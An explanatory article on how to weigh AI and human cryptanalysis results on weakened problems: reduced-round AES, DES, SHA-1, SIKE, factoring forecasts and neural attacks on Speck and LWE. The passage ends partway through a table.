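# Interpreting AI capability claims demonstrated on weakened versions of hard problems

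## What counts as a weakened version of a hard problem

A weakened version of a hard problem is an easier form of it, made by changing its size, rules or assumptions. For example, mathematicians prove special cases of conjectures, and cryptographers attack ciphers after removing some of the scrambling. AI systems often succeed on such versions before they succeed on the full-strength version, meaning the problem as people use it or first posed it. Forecasters then have to decide how much weight to give the early success.

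In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made an attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) 200 to 800 times faster. AES protects a large share of the world's internet traffic. Its most common form, AES-128, scrambles data in ten passes, called rounds, but the attack works only on a weakened version with seven. Even then, the attacker must first persuade the holder of the key to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, a number with 32 digits.

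The answer depends on whether the question is about the cipher or the AI, and news coverage tends to confuse the two. The headline of Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems* ended with "is your data under threat?", though the article explained that the real AES was unaffected. The cryptographer Matthew Green treated the questions separately in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). As a finding about AES, he rated the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and far from any practical use, but he found Anthropic's work "pretty damn impressive" as a sign of what AI can now do in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers.

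Those verdicts are compatible because they depend on different facts. The verdict on AES depends on how many rounds the attack breaks and what resources it requires, not on who found it. The verdict on the AI depends on how hard other people had already tried and how much help the AI had. Seven-round AES is a weakened cipher but not an easy problem. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *CryptanalysisBench*, a test of AI models on real cryptographic schemes. Their scaled-down targets may be of little interest to cryptographers and still be hard enough to measure a model's ability. One result can be much more probable if "this system can do research" is true than if it is false (a large likelihood ratio), but about equally probable whether "AES will be broken" is true or false (a ratio close to one).

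Failures need the same care. An AI that cannot break full AES has failed at something that no human has done and that may be impossible. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that some schemes in their benchmark may have no practical attack, so no model could ever score on them. This is a large part of why researchers test on weakened versions.

### Keys, rounds and bits of security

A cipher uses a secret number, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one. AES-128 has a 128-bit key and ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and blends in material from the key. A single round hides very little, but the full ten have held up since the 1990s. According to Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the best attacks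 on the whole cipher beat guessing the key by about two bits, a factor of four. Apart from those marginal attacks, attacks on AES-128 have reached at most seven rounds, and the remaining three are its security margin.

Guessing here means brute-force search, trying every possible key until one works. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work. Cryptographers measure every other kind of attack on the same scale. Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé write in *Universal security* that a system offers k bits of security if breaking it takes an effort of 2^k, in some agreed unit such as one encryption.

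Exponential notation makes enormous differences look small. 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, and 2^100 is about 1.15 billion billion times as large. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 18 minutes to perform 2^40 steps and about 40 trillion years to perform 2^100. Making the 2^100-step attack 800 times faster, the top of Anthropic's range, would still leave it taking about 50 billion years.

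Better hardware is of limited help. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, LineShine, performs 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion calculations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If each calculation counted as a step, LineShine would finish 2^40 steps in half a microsecond and 2^100 in about 18,000 years. The real times would be longer, since a step usually means a whole encryption, which Nasr and Carlini count as 160 table lookups. Lenstra and colleagues measured the effort by how much water the same energy would boil. With the computers of about 2009, a 35-bit attack would use enough energy to boil a teaspoonful, a 90-bit attack enough to boil Lake Geneva, and a 114-bit attack enough to boil all the water on Earth.

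AES is a symmetric cipher, meaning the sender and receiver hold the same key. In public-key cryptography, each person has one key to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can use the published key to send that person encrypted messages or check their digital signatures. The two kinds of system give attackers different things to exploit, because designers of symmetric ciphers can combine many messy operations and then add rounds, whereas designers of public-key systems need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a secret shortcut. Green counts only a handful of good ones. RSA, the best-known public-key system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Newer designs use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

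Key length is also a poor guide to strength outside symmetric cryptography. Factoring a number is much faster than trying every possible key, so Lenstra and colleagues estimate that RSA provides about 76 bits of security with a 1,024-bit key and about 106 with a 2,048-bit key.

The word "break" can mislead because in academic usage it covers any attack that takes less work than brute force. Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, gives the example of an attack that needs 2^110 encryptions against a cipher whose keys take 2^128 to search. It counts as a break even if it also needs impractical amounts of data or storage. Such an attack is theoretical, meaning that it beats the claimed security on paper but nobody can run it. Aumasson (2019), in *Too Much Crypto*, objects that the difference between 2^200 and 2^256 operations doesn't affect anyone's safety, since both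 are out of reach forever, and proposes a graded vocabulary. A cipher is "analyzed" when a publishable attack does no better than brute force, "attacked" when the attack takes fewer operations than brute force but is still impossible to run (2^220 against a 256-bit key), "wounded" when the attack enters a danger zone around 2^100 operations, and "broken" at about 2^80, where someone might actually carry it out.

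A practical attack runs to completion on real computers, which makes it easy to check. Anyone can choose a random key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. A theoretical attack is a long argument about what a computation would do, and experts have to check it by working through the argument.

### How people weaken a problem

The table gives an example of each common way to make a hard problem easier.

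| What changes | Weakened version | Full-strength version |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitions | 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, which Claude attacked in under an hour on a desktop computer (Anthropic) | 24 rounds |
| Smaller parameters | HAWK-256, a small size of a proposed signature scheme, where Claude cut the cost of an attack from 2^64 to 2^38 (Anthropic) | The larger sizes proposed for real use |
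| Extra help for the solver | The signature scheme AIMer, with one secret reused under about 109 different public settings (Fluri and colleagues) | One public setting, fixed when the user creates the key |
| A special case or partial bound | A proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis puts them, up from 41.6% (Anthropic) | All the zeros that the hypothesis covers |
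| Restricted rules | A video game in which both sides must choose from a short list of characters | The game as people play it, with every character |
| A simplified test | Puzzles in which the setter has planted a flaw for the solver to find (Fluri and colleagues) | Schemes whose designers tried to leave no flaw |

Real results often combine several of these. The AES attack targets a cipher with fewer rounds than the real one and also assumes a large supply of chosen plaintexts. A researcher can also remove a component. One of Schneier's exercises for students uses a 12-round version of DES, an older standard cipher, with the substitution tables removed. The researcher can also choose a weaker goal. Aumasson mentions an attack on 12 rounds of AES that only detects that the cipher's output departs from randomness. Nobody worries about it, even though 12 rounds sounds far worse than seven.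 A round count is therefore close to meaningless unless one also knows what the attacker was given and what the attack achieved.

In the reverse case, a method outperforms its rivals only on problems far larger than anyone uses. Computer scientists often compare methods asymptotically, by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, but the method with slower growth can still take more steps at a particular size. For example, if one method needs 2^n steps on a problem of size n and another needs 2^100 × n^3, the second grows much more slowly but takes more steps at every size up to n = 120.

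In November 2026 Anthropic shared a result of this type, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack current lattice standards than known attacks do, and that those attacks are themselves far from feasible. The group called the algorithm's scale "galactic", a term for algorithms that are useful only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concluded that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken. The deployed problems are smaller than those on which the algorithm would be useful, and a result can fail to carry over to smaller problems just as badly as a result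 on a toy problem can fail to carry over to larger ones.

### When success carries over

Success on a weakened version may not carry over, or transfer, to the full-strength problem if the difficulty jumps at a threshold. For AES, Fluri and colleagues report that the best known attacks take roughly 2^16 steps on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven (the last figure predates Anthropic's improvement). At a billion steps per second, these attacks would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, 18 minutes and 40 trillion years. The sixth round multiplies the work by 2^24, or about 17 million, and the seventh multiplies it by 2^60, so someone who had seen only the five- and six-round results might have greatly underestimated the work for seven.

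In other cases the method works only because the problem was weakened. Brute force is the clearest example. Nasr and Carlini checked their attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try every 24-bit key in a sixtieth of a second, but it would need about ten billion trillion years to try every 128-bit key. More sophisticated methods can have the same limitation. Many textbook attacks on shrunken schemes work only because some number in the scheme has become small, and Fluri and colleagues do not expect those attacks to work on the original schemes.

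Weakening a problem can also add a flaw that the original never had. A success that exploits such a flaw is a scaling artefact. Fluri and colleagues found such a flaw in their reduced version of Twister, a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Their procedure for shrinking Twister had accidentally cut short the loop that feeds the message in, so the last words of a message had no effect on its fingerprint. This made it trivial to find two messages with the same fingerprint, which is normally hard. An AI that spots this flaw has shown some skill at reading code, but its success is not evidence about the security of the original Twister.

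Transfer works best when difficulty grows smoothly and the same method keeps working as the problem grows. RSA is the standard example. Lenstra and colleagues describe how researchers time the factoring of small numbers and extrapolate: if factoring an n-bit number takes time T, an m-bit number should take T × N(m)/N(n), where

N(k) = exp(1.923 × (ln 2^k)^(1/3) × (ln ln 2^k)^(2/3)).

Under the formula, the work of factoring rises smoothly with the size of the number. Factoring a 768-bit number, completed in 2009, took about a year on 2,000 processor cores. Going from 768 to 1,024 bits multiplies the work by about 1,200, so a 1,024-bit key would take roughly two million core-years. The solved problem thus gives a usable forecast for the unsolved one. Lenstra and colleagues apply the formula only when m is not much bigger than n. They call the step from 1,024 to 2,048 bits trickier, but tentatively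 estimate that it makes factoring a billion times harder. These estimates all assume the same factoring method, and a better one would lower them.

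## How cryptanalysts read attacks on reduced-round ciphers

Ciphers such as AES have no counterpart to the factoring formula, so nobody can calculate the strength of ten rounds from the resources needed to break five. Cryptanalysts instead keep a record of how many rounds they can attack and what resources each attack requires.

DES, the US encryption standard of the mid-1970s, has 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. After 15 years of study, nobody had published an attack on it faster than trying the keys. Biham and Shamir (1993) write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* that this lack of progress led many researchers to study versions with fewer rounds. Attacks on reduced versions show how large a cipher's security margin is. They can also matter directly, because designers reuse parts of ciphers. Bar-On, Keller and colleagues note in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round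 AES* that several lightweight ciphers and hash functions contain only a few rounds of AES.

Aumasson regards most reduced-round attacks as essentially negative results. A researcher who has failed to break a cipher can still publish by breaking one more round than the previous attack. Such an attack is good news for the cipher's designers, because it means capable people worked on the cipher and got only part of the way. Aumasson worries more about a cipher with no published attacks, since perhaps nobody has tried to break it.

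### What counts as an attack

An attack has to beat brute force, and cryptanalysts report how much time, memory and data it needs, with data meaning the number of encrypted messages. Sun, List and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*, add a limit on the data. They write that the aim is to break as many rounds as possible with less than the full codebook, the complete list of possible plaintexts and their encryptions. Someone who has the full codebook can read every message without knowing the key.

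The attacker's assumed powers matter as much as the resources an attack requires. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker can use only messages that other people happened to send, while a chosen-plaintext attack lets the attacker pick them. Sun and colleagues needed about 2^118 steps to attack seven rounds of AES-128 with known plaintexts, and the best earlier known-plaintext attack reached only six rounds. With chosen plaintexts, seven rounds could already be attacked in 2^99 steps in 2013. A related-key attack goes further and assumes messages encrypted under several keys that are related in a particular way. Aumasson cites one that covers all 14 rounds of AES-256 in 2^99.5 steps, but it needs four keys related in a way that is unusual even for this kind of research.

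Readers can easily confuse how much data an attack needs with how long the analysis takes. The attack on DES that Marc (1993) described in *Biham and Shamir on cracking DES*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, needs the encryptions of 2^47 plaintexts chosen by the attacker, and analysing them takes 2^37 time. Marc mistakenly gave 2^37 as the number of chosen plaintexts needed to find a key, which is about a thousand times too low.

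Published tables usually first list the number of rounds attacked out of the total. The figures below are from Fluri and colleagues, who collected the leading attacks that are still impractical to run. The last column compares each attack's time with the time needed to try every key.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Data | Time | Key search | Speed-up over key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^128 | 2^29 |
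| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^127.7 | 2^148.2 | 2^256 | 2^108 |
| Katan-32 | 124 of 254 | 2^31 | 2^76 | 2^80 | 16 times |
| Present-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^63.93 | 2^78.87 | 2^80 | 2 times |
| Simon-32/64 | 23 of 32 | 2^31.19 | 2^61.84 | 2^64 | 4 times |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^30.26 | 2^60.58 | 2^64 | 11 times |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 of 32 | 2^59.5 | 2^61.8 | 2^64 | 5 times |

The share of rounds an attack covers doesn't show how much it improves on brute force. The attack on Present covers nearly all of the cipher's rounds, but it is only about twice as fast as trying every key and uses 95% of the codebook. The attack on ChaCha covers only seven rounds, a much smaller share of the cipher, but on those rounds it is far faster than brute force.

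Even the time column makes some attacks look better than they are, because it leaves out memory. Aumasson points out that the 2013 attack on seven-round AES needs 2^100 bytes of storage, about 270 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. Anyone who could build that much storage could build processors instead. By that accounting the attack gains nothing over brute force, because 2^28 processors working in parallel would search all 2^128 keys in the time one processor takes for 2^100 steps.

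### Why a straight line through round counts misleads

Attacks on five and six rounds of AES take 2^16 and 2^40 steps. Extending the exponents in a straight line gives 2^64 steps for seven rounds, but the actual figure before 2026 was about 2^100, some 69 billion times as large.

The line also changes from year to year. In Aumasson's history, the best attacks of 1998 took 2^45 steps for five rounds and 2^72 for six, which would put seven rounds at 2^99. Two years later the figures were 2^35 and 2^44, which would put seven rounds at 2^53. The seven-round attack he lists for 2000 took 2^155 steps, so it beat brute force only against versions of AES with longer keys. The 1998 line matches the cost that cryptanalysts reached in 2013, but I think that was luck, since the later lines used better data and were far less accurate.

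The jumps come from how these attacks work. Typically the attacker knows a pattern that persists through the middle rounds of the cipher, guesses enough of the key to undo the outer rounds, and checks whether the pattern appears. In a textbook attack that Nasr and Carlini describe, the pattern spans four rounds. Attacking five rounds then requires guessing two bytes of key material, or 65,536 possibilities. Attacking seven requires guessing nine bytes, or nearly five billion trillion possibilities, because each byte next to the middle depends on four bytes one round further out. Adding one more round on either side requires guessing all 16 bytes of a round's key, which alone takes as much work as brute force against AES-128.

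### Do attacks always get better?

Schneier popularised a saying he had heard came from inside the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better, they never get worse." DES is the best example of this.

At a conference in August 1990, Biham and Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two plaintexts changes as both pass through the cipher. According to the abstract of *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991), the method broke eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a PC and was faster than brute force on up to 15 rounds. On the full 16 rounds, it was slower than brute force, which takes 2^55 steps because a symmetry in DES halves the search. Sixteen months after the conference, in a paper dated 19 December 1991, they described an attack on the full cipher that took 2^37 steps of analysis.

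The work needed to attack DES rose steadily as rounds were added, unlike the work needed to attack AES. The attack relies on a pattern that repeats every two rounds and survives each repetition about once in 234 tries, so two more rounds require about 234 times as many plaintexts. Eight rounds take 2^14 plaintexts, and the full sixteen take 2^47. The 1991 advance was a way to choose plaintexts in batches so that the attack could cover one extra round without extra work. By the paper's formulas, a 17-round DES would have needed about 2^55 plaintexts, so one more round would have made the attack no better than brute force.

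Not all of the other reduced-round attacks on DES extended to the full cipher. Chaum and Evertse attacked six rounds in 2^54 steps, but their method did not work on eight or more. Davies attacked eight rounds with a method that would have needed more plaintexts than exist to reach 16, but Biham and Biryukov, in *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES*, later extended it to the full cipher with a complexity of 2^50. Theirs was the third method to beat brute force on full DES. The second, linear cryptanalysis, was the first that anyone ran to completion. Mitsuru Matsui did so in 1994, in 50 days on 12 workstations, using 2^43 plaintexts that he had encrypted himself. In practice the short key was the bigger problem, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key by brute force in under three days.

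A later analysis found that one of these attacks, the differential attack on DES, needs about 2^48.34 chosen plaintexts on average when the key stays fixed, two and a half times the original estimate. Published research also lagged behind secret work. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES at IBM, disclosed in 1994 that the team had known of differential cryptanalysis by 1974.

SHA-1, a hash function that the US government published in 1995, lost its margin much faster. It has 80 steps and a 160-bit fingerprint, and finding a collision (two messages with the same fingerprint) by brute force takes about 2^80 tries. In January 2005 Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald published an attack on 53 steps. The next month Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on all 80 that would take about 2^69 computations, and by August Wang and other colleagues had lowered the estimate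 to 2^63. Nobody produced a collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one with about 2^63 computations. Aumasson notes that they used a refined version of the 2005 attack and needed close to the amount of computation estimated in 2005. Much of the 12-year delay was spent waiting for computing to become cheap enough.

AES-128 has gone the other way. The date of the first seven-round attack depends on the rules. In 2000 Niels Ferguson and colleagues published one that takes 2^120 steps but needs all but one in 512 of the possible plaintexts. Jean (2012), in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, lists an attack from 2008 with more reasonable data, while Nasr and Carlini give the title of first to one from 2010. Whichever date one prefers, the number of rounds has stayed the same and the cost has fallen:

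| Year | Chosen plaintexts | Time for seven rounds of AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | almost 2^128 | 2^120 |
| 2008 | 2^112.2 | 2^117.2 |
| 2010 | 2^106.2 | 2^110.2 |
| 2013 | 2^97 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

That is an improvement of about a billionfold in time over 26 years, without an eighth round.

*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) is an exception, because it attacks all ten rounds of AES-128, in 2^126.1 steps. The technique still works through essentially every key, but it saves some work by sharing calculations among groups of keys. Aumasson thinks the 2^126.1 figure overstates the gain, because the attack actually takes more resources than plain brute force. If the attack is counted, AES-128 has no security margin. Fluri and colleagues leave it out and put the frontier at seven rounds, which is the more useful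 figure.

ChaCha, a cipher that protects much web traffic, has a similar history. Neves (2018), in the mailing-list thread *[RFC PATCH 3/9] crypto*, observed that ten years of work had reduced the complexity of attacking seven rounds only from 2^248 to 2^235, and that every attack seemed to "hit a wall at 8 rounds". By 2025 the complexity for seven rounds had fallen to 2^148, a far bigger drop than in the decade Neves described. An attack with higher complexity had reached 7.5 rounds, but none had reached eight.

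The saying has held up well for the amount of computation an attack needs, but poorly for the number of rounds it can break. Aumasson's explanation is that refining an existing technique brings small gains, while large ones come from new kinds of attack. Attacks on ChaCha since 2018 suggest that gains against a fixed number of rounds can be very large and still leave the full cipher out of reach.

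### Factoring and SIKE

Public-key cryptography has both a better example of forecasting from small cases and a worse one.

Extrapolation works better for factoring. Emmanuel Thomé and five colleagues factored a 795-bit number in 2019, using about 900 core-years, and an 829-bit number in 2020, using about 2,700. The work tripled, and the formula that Lenstra and colleagues use gives a factor of 2.7. The formula is less accurate over a longer gap. Starting from the 768-bit record of 2009, it gives about 12,000 core-years for the 829-bit number, more than four times the actual figure, partly because processors and software had improved. That error is still small compared with the one in the AES example.

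SIKE was a public-key scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Its security rested on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between two elliptic curves. Its size depended on a prime number, which had 434 bits in the smallest version proposed for use. Microsoft offered a prize for breaking a toy version with a 182-bit prime. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto won it in 2021 with a refined search that took less than ten core-years and 256 tebibytes of storage.

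The time that kind of search takes grows roughly with the fourth root of the prime, so the 434-bit version should have been about 2^63 times harder. Anyone forecasting from the toy version would have concluded that SIKE was safe. In July 2022, weeks after the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the 434-bit version in about an hour on a single processor core. Instead of the search that solved the toy version, they used a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, together with extra information that SIKE's users had to reveal.

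Such collapses are more likely where a scheme has a rich mathematical structure, because a theorem from another field may apply to it. For this reason, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, limits his optimism to symmetric cryptography. He gives another example of a collapse, a family of elliptic curves whose estimated security fell from 128 bits to 59. He argues that symmetric ciphers lack such structure, and that almost every attack on them is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored at length. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't rule out a new idea.

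### How many rounds are enough?

Aumasson argues in *Too Much Crypto* that if attacks on a symmetric cipher level off, the cipher may have more rounds than it needs. Designers start with a generous number because they don't want their cipher to be broken. Years of analysis then show how much of the margin is unnecessary, but hardly anyone reduces it. The designers of Keccak, which became the SHA-3 hash standard, raised its rounds from 18 to 24 after researchers found a statistical oddity in 18 rounds. By the end of the SHA-3 competition it was clear that 24 was very cautious, but the standard still uses 24.

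Extra rounds cost time and energy, since a cipher with half as many rounds runs about twice as fast. In the January 2020 version of the paper, Aumasson proposed the following numbers:

| Design | Standard rounds | Proposed rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| AES-192 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| AES-256 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 times |
| BLAKE2b (hash function) | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |
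| BLAKE2s (hash function) | 10 | 7 | 1.4 times |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4 times |

He chose them so that, in his judgement, no attack would ever come close to being practical. He did not promise that every attack would take more computation than brute force, which is the usual academic standard. He also argues that real attackers have easier options, such as stealing a key through a software bug, which takes far less effort than 2^90 operations.

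Schneier took the opposite view in 2009, after the related-key attacks on AES-256. He wrote that if cryptanalysts can break n rounds, designers should use two or three times n, because nobody wants to keep revising the standard. He suggested 16, 20 and 28 rounds for the three versions of AES. Fluri and colleagues note that ciphers sit in hardware and protocols that take years to replace, and that a break can expose past systems as well as current ones. An unnecessary round adds a small delay, which is minor compared with the harm a missing round could do.

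Each side has some evidence. In 2000, Schneier predicted that someone would find an academic attack on AES within five years, which turned out to be too pessimistic. BLAKE3, a seven-round successor to BLAKE2, follows Aumasson's reasoning, and his *Too Much Crypto explained* lists the programming tools and cloud services that have adopted it. In July 2026 he was still confident that AI models would not disprove his conjectures. On the other side, Kravatte, a scheme built from the same components as SHA-3, used only four rounds in places, and cryptanalysts found attacks below its 128-bit target, although Aumasson doubts that they amount to a real break.

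Of the proposals to cut rounds, the one for ChaCha has held up least well. An eight-round version is now only half a round beyond the best attack. It still meets Aumasson's standard, because 2^148 steps is as impossible as 2^235, but by Schneier's standard it never had a meaningful security margin. The argument hardly matters for AES-128, since dropping a round would save only about a tenth of the time.

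In a result such as "seven of ten rounds", the total reflects how cautious the designers were. The best known attacks on ChaCha and AES-128 both reach seven rounds, which is 35% of ChaCha's 20 rounds but 70% of AES-128's 10. Neither attack is anywhere near practical.

### How often the full cipher fell

Among the symmetric designs here, reduced-round work led to meaningful attacks on the full versions of DES and SHA-1, but not AES-128 or ChaCha. The last step from reduced-round attacks to the full version was quick, taking 16 months for DES and about a month for SHA-1. Turning the theoretical attack into a practical one took longer, 12 years for SHA-1, while for DES, brute force and a different technique produced practical attacks first. The best attacks on AES-128 have stayed at seven rounds for as long as it has been a standard, and those on ChaCha have stayed at about seven since 2008.

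These cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, so two out of four is not a usable base rate. Fluri and colleagues collected a broader sample, which includes 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, covering nearly all the losing entries plus AES. Practical attacks exist on 47 of them, or about a quarter, and all of those except SIKE were eliminated in the first or second round. Most of these attacks therefore broke young designs that few people had studied. This sample is also biased, because it leaves out the other winners. Some of the 136 candidates with no known practical attack may lack one only because researchers lost interest after those designs were eliminated.

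## Neural networks on small ciphers and small lattice problems

People found most of the attacks described so far by reasoning about how a cipher works. Another approach is to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on large amounts of a cipher's output and see whether it finds a weakness. In 2015 Schneier wrote that neural networks did not work well in "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography". Gohr (2019) quoted that remark in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* and presented an exception.

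### Gohr's attack on Speck

Aron Gohr tested a neural network on Speck-32/64, a cipher for small devices that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. The full cipher has 22 rounds and a 64-bit key. Gohr used only a few rounds to encrypt pairs of plaintexts that differed in one chosen bit, then mixed the resulting ciphertext pairs with random pairs. The network classified each pair as real or random, so guessing would be right half the time. The conventional method uses a table of the probability of each difference between the two ciphertexts.

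| Rounds of Speck-32/64 | Accuracy of the difference table | Accuracy of Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

The network had a small but clear lead up to seven rounds. At eight rounds, ordinary training failed, so Gohr trained the network in stages, and its lead shrank to about twice the measurement error. The signal also weakened. The number of pairs an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the accuracy margin over 50%, so going from seven rounds to eight multiplies that number by about 70.

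To recover a key, the attacker guesses key material and undoes the last round, as in the attacks on AES, but uses the network to check the guess. Gohr noticed that the scores for wrong guesses also contain information about how they are wrong, which lets the search jump to better ones. Adding two rounds at the start by conventional means extended the attack from nine rounds to 11. The 11-round attack found the key in 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor, equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack on 11 rounds, which Itai Dinur published in 2014, needed about 2^46.

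That is a speed-up of about 200 times, on half of the cipher's rounds. Dinur's method covered more rounds, though, reaching 14 in an estimated 2^63 steps, half the work of trying every key.

### What the network had learned

The difference table already held an estimated probability for every output difference, so the network had to be using something besides the difference. Gohr tested this by combining both ciphertexts in a pair with the same random value, which scrambles them but leaves their difference unchanged. Without retraining, the network distinguished scrambled five-round pairs from untouched ones 70.7% of the time.

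In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), Benamira, Gerault and colleagues worked out most of how the network recognizes real pairs. They took five-round pairs that the network had confidently classified as real and decrypted them by one or two rounds. They found that particular bits followed a pattern two rounds before the end. About 88% of real pairs fit this pattern, and the network classified more than 99% of those as real.

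Benamira and colleagues wrote a program that did the same job without a neural network. It undoes the last round with each of the 4,096 possible values of the relevant key bits, looks up how common the resulting differences are, and takes the average. On five, six and seven rounds it scored 93.0%, 78.8% and 60.3%, close to the network's results, and on five rounds it gave the same answer as the network for 97.6% of pairs. They estimated that it needed slightly less computation than the network.

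So the network had found a better way to use a familiar kind of cryptanalysis, rather than a new kind, and specialists had missed it on a well-studied cipher. The network also depended on a person choosing a good starting difference. When Benamira and colleagues retrained it with the difference that conventional analysis rates best for five rounds, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 75.9%.

### From distinguisher to first filter

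Gohr's result started a small field. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues surveyed its first five years in *SoK* and counted 178 works citing the original paper by May 2024. The best of these works included practical attacks on 13 rounds of Speck-32/64 and on 16 of the 32 rounds of Simon-32/64, a related cipher. Gerault and colleagues also found severe methodological flaws in some peer-reviewed papers.

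The networks stayed tiny by modern standards (Gohr's had about 100,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), and Gerault and colleagues hoped that larger ones would find subtler weaknesses. There was some reason to doubt this, because in one study they reviewed, cutting Gohr's network from ten layers of its main component to one caused no significant loss of accuracy on seven or eight rounds. Researchers did not extend the network's reach on Speck-32/64 from eight rounds to nine until 2025.

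More recent work uses neural networks to guide the search for conventional attacks. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025; published at EUROCRYPT 2026) applied this approach to SKINNY, another cipher for small devices. An integral attack encrypts a set of plaintexts that runs through every value of certain bits, then looks for output bits whose sum over the set is predictable. The networks found good sets that existing automated search tools had often missed. Zhang and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind these findings, improved the search tools accordingly and built conventional attacks from the results.

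One of those attacks recovers the key of 16-round SKINNY, in the versions whose key is as long as the block, and improves on the previous best by two rounds. The "previous best" is presumably the best integral attack, since Fluri and colleagues list a 17-round attack on the 64-bit version, which has 32 rounds in full.

*On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* (Peyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, neural methods of Gohr's type had not shown "a clear round advantage" over the strongest comparable conventional attacks. Its experiment suggests one reason. A known way of telling 18 rounds of Speck-128/128 from random data joins stretches of five, eight and five rounds. For the middle eight, a network repeatedly found combinations of bits with a much stronger signal than the combination people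 had chosen. But when Peyrin and colleagues extended the network's combinations through the last five rounds, the signal over all 18 was considerably weaker than with the combination people had chosen. The network could not learn from eight-round data which combinations would work well over 18 rounds.

### SALSA and Learning With Errors

Machine learning had a different sort of target in Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem behind much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The secret s is a list of n whole numbers, where n is called the dimension. The attacker sees many random lists a, each with a value

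b = a·s + e (mod q),

where a·s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means that totals wrap around on reaching q, the modulus. The task is to find s. Without the wrap-around, ordinary linear regression would do it.

Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict b from a. A network that does this even moderately well has learned information about s, which they extracted by feeding it specially chosen inputs. The method recovered secrets in dimensions from 30 to 128, and they wrote that it "may scale to attack real-world LWE-based cryptosystems". *NoMod* (2025), which presents a later attack, credits it as the first end-to-end machine-learning attack on LWE with small, sparse secrets.

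The secrets, however, consisted of zeros and at most four ones. Only about 11 million such secrets exist in dimension 128, so a short program could try them all in seconds.

The next versions quickly reached higher dimensions. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and Sotáková, 2023) reached dimension 350 after first running the data through lattice reduction, a conventional technique that makes many of the numbers in the vector *a* much smaller. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) reached 512 and *Salsa Fresca* (2024) reached 1,024. *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) then tried the attack on the dimension and modulus of Kyber, the LWE-based scheme that NIST standardised in 2024.

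| Target | Largest dimension | Size of modulus | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA, 2022 (Wenger and colleagues) | 128 | 9 bits | Zeros and up to 4 ones |
| PICANTE, 2023 (Li and colleagues) | 350 | 32 bits | Zeros and up to 60 ones |
| VERDE, 2023 (*SALSA VERDE*) | 512 | 63 bits | Mostly zeros, with some 1s and −1s |
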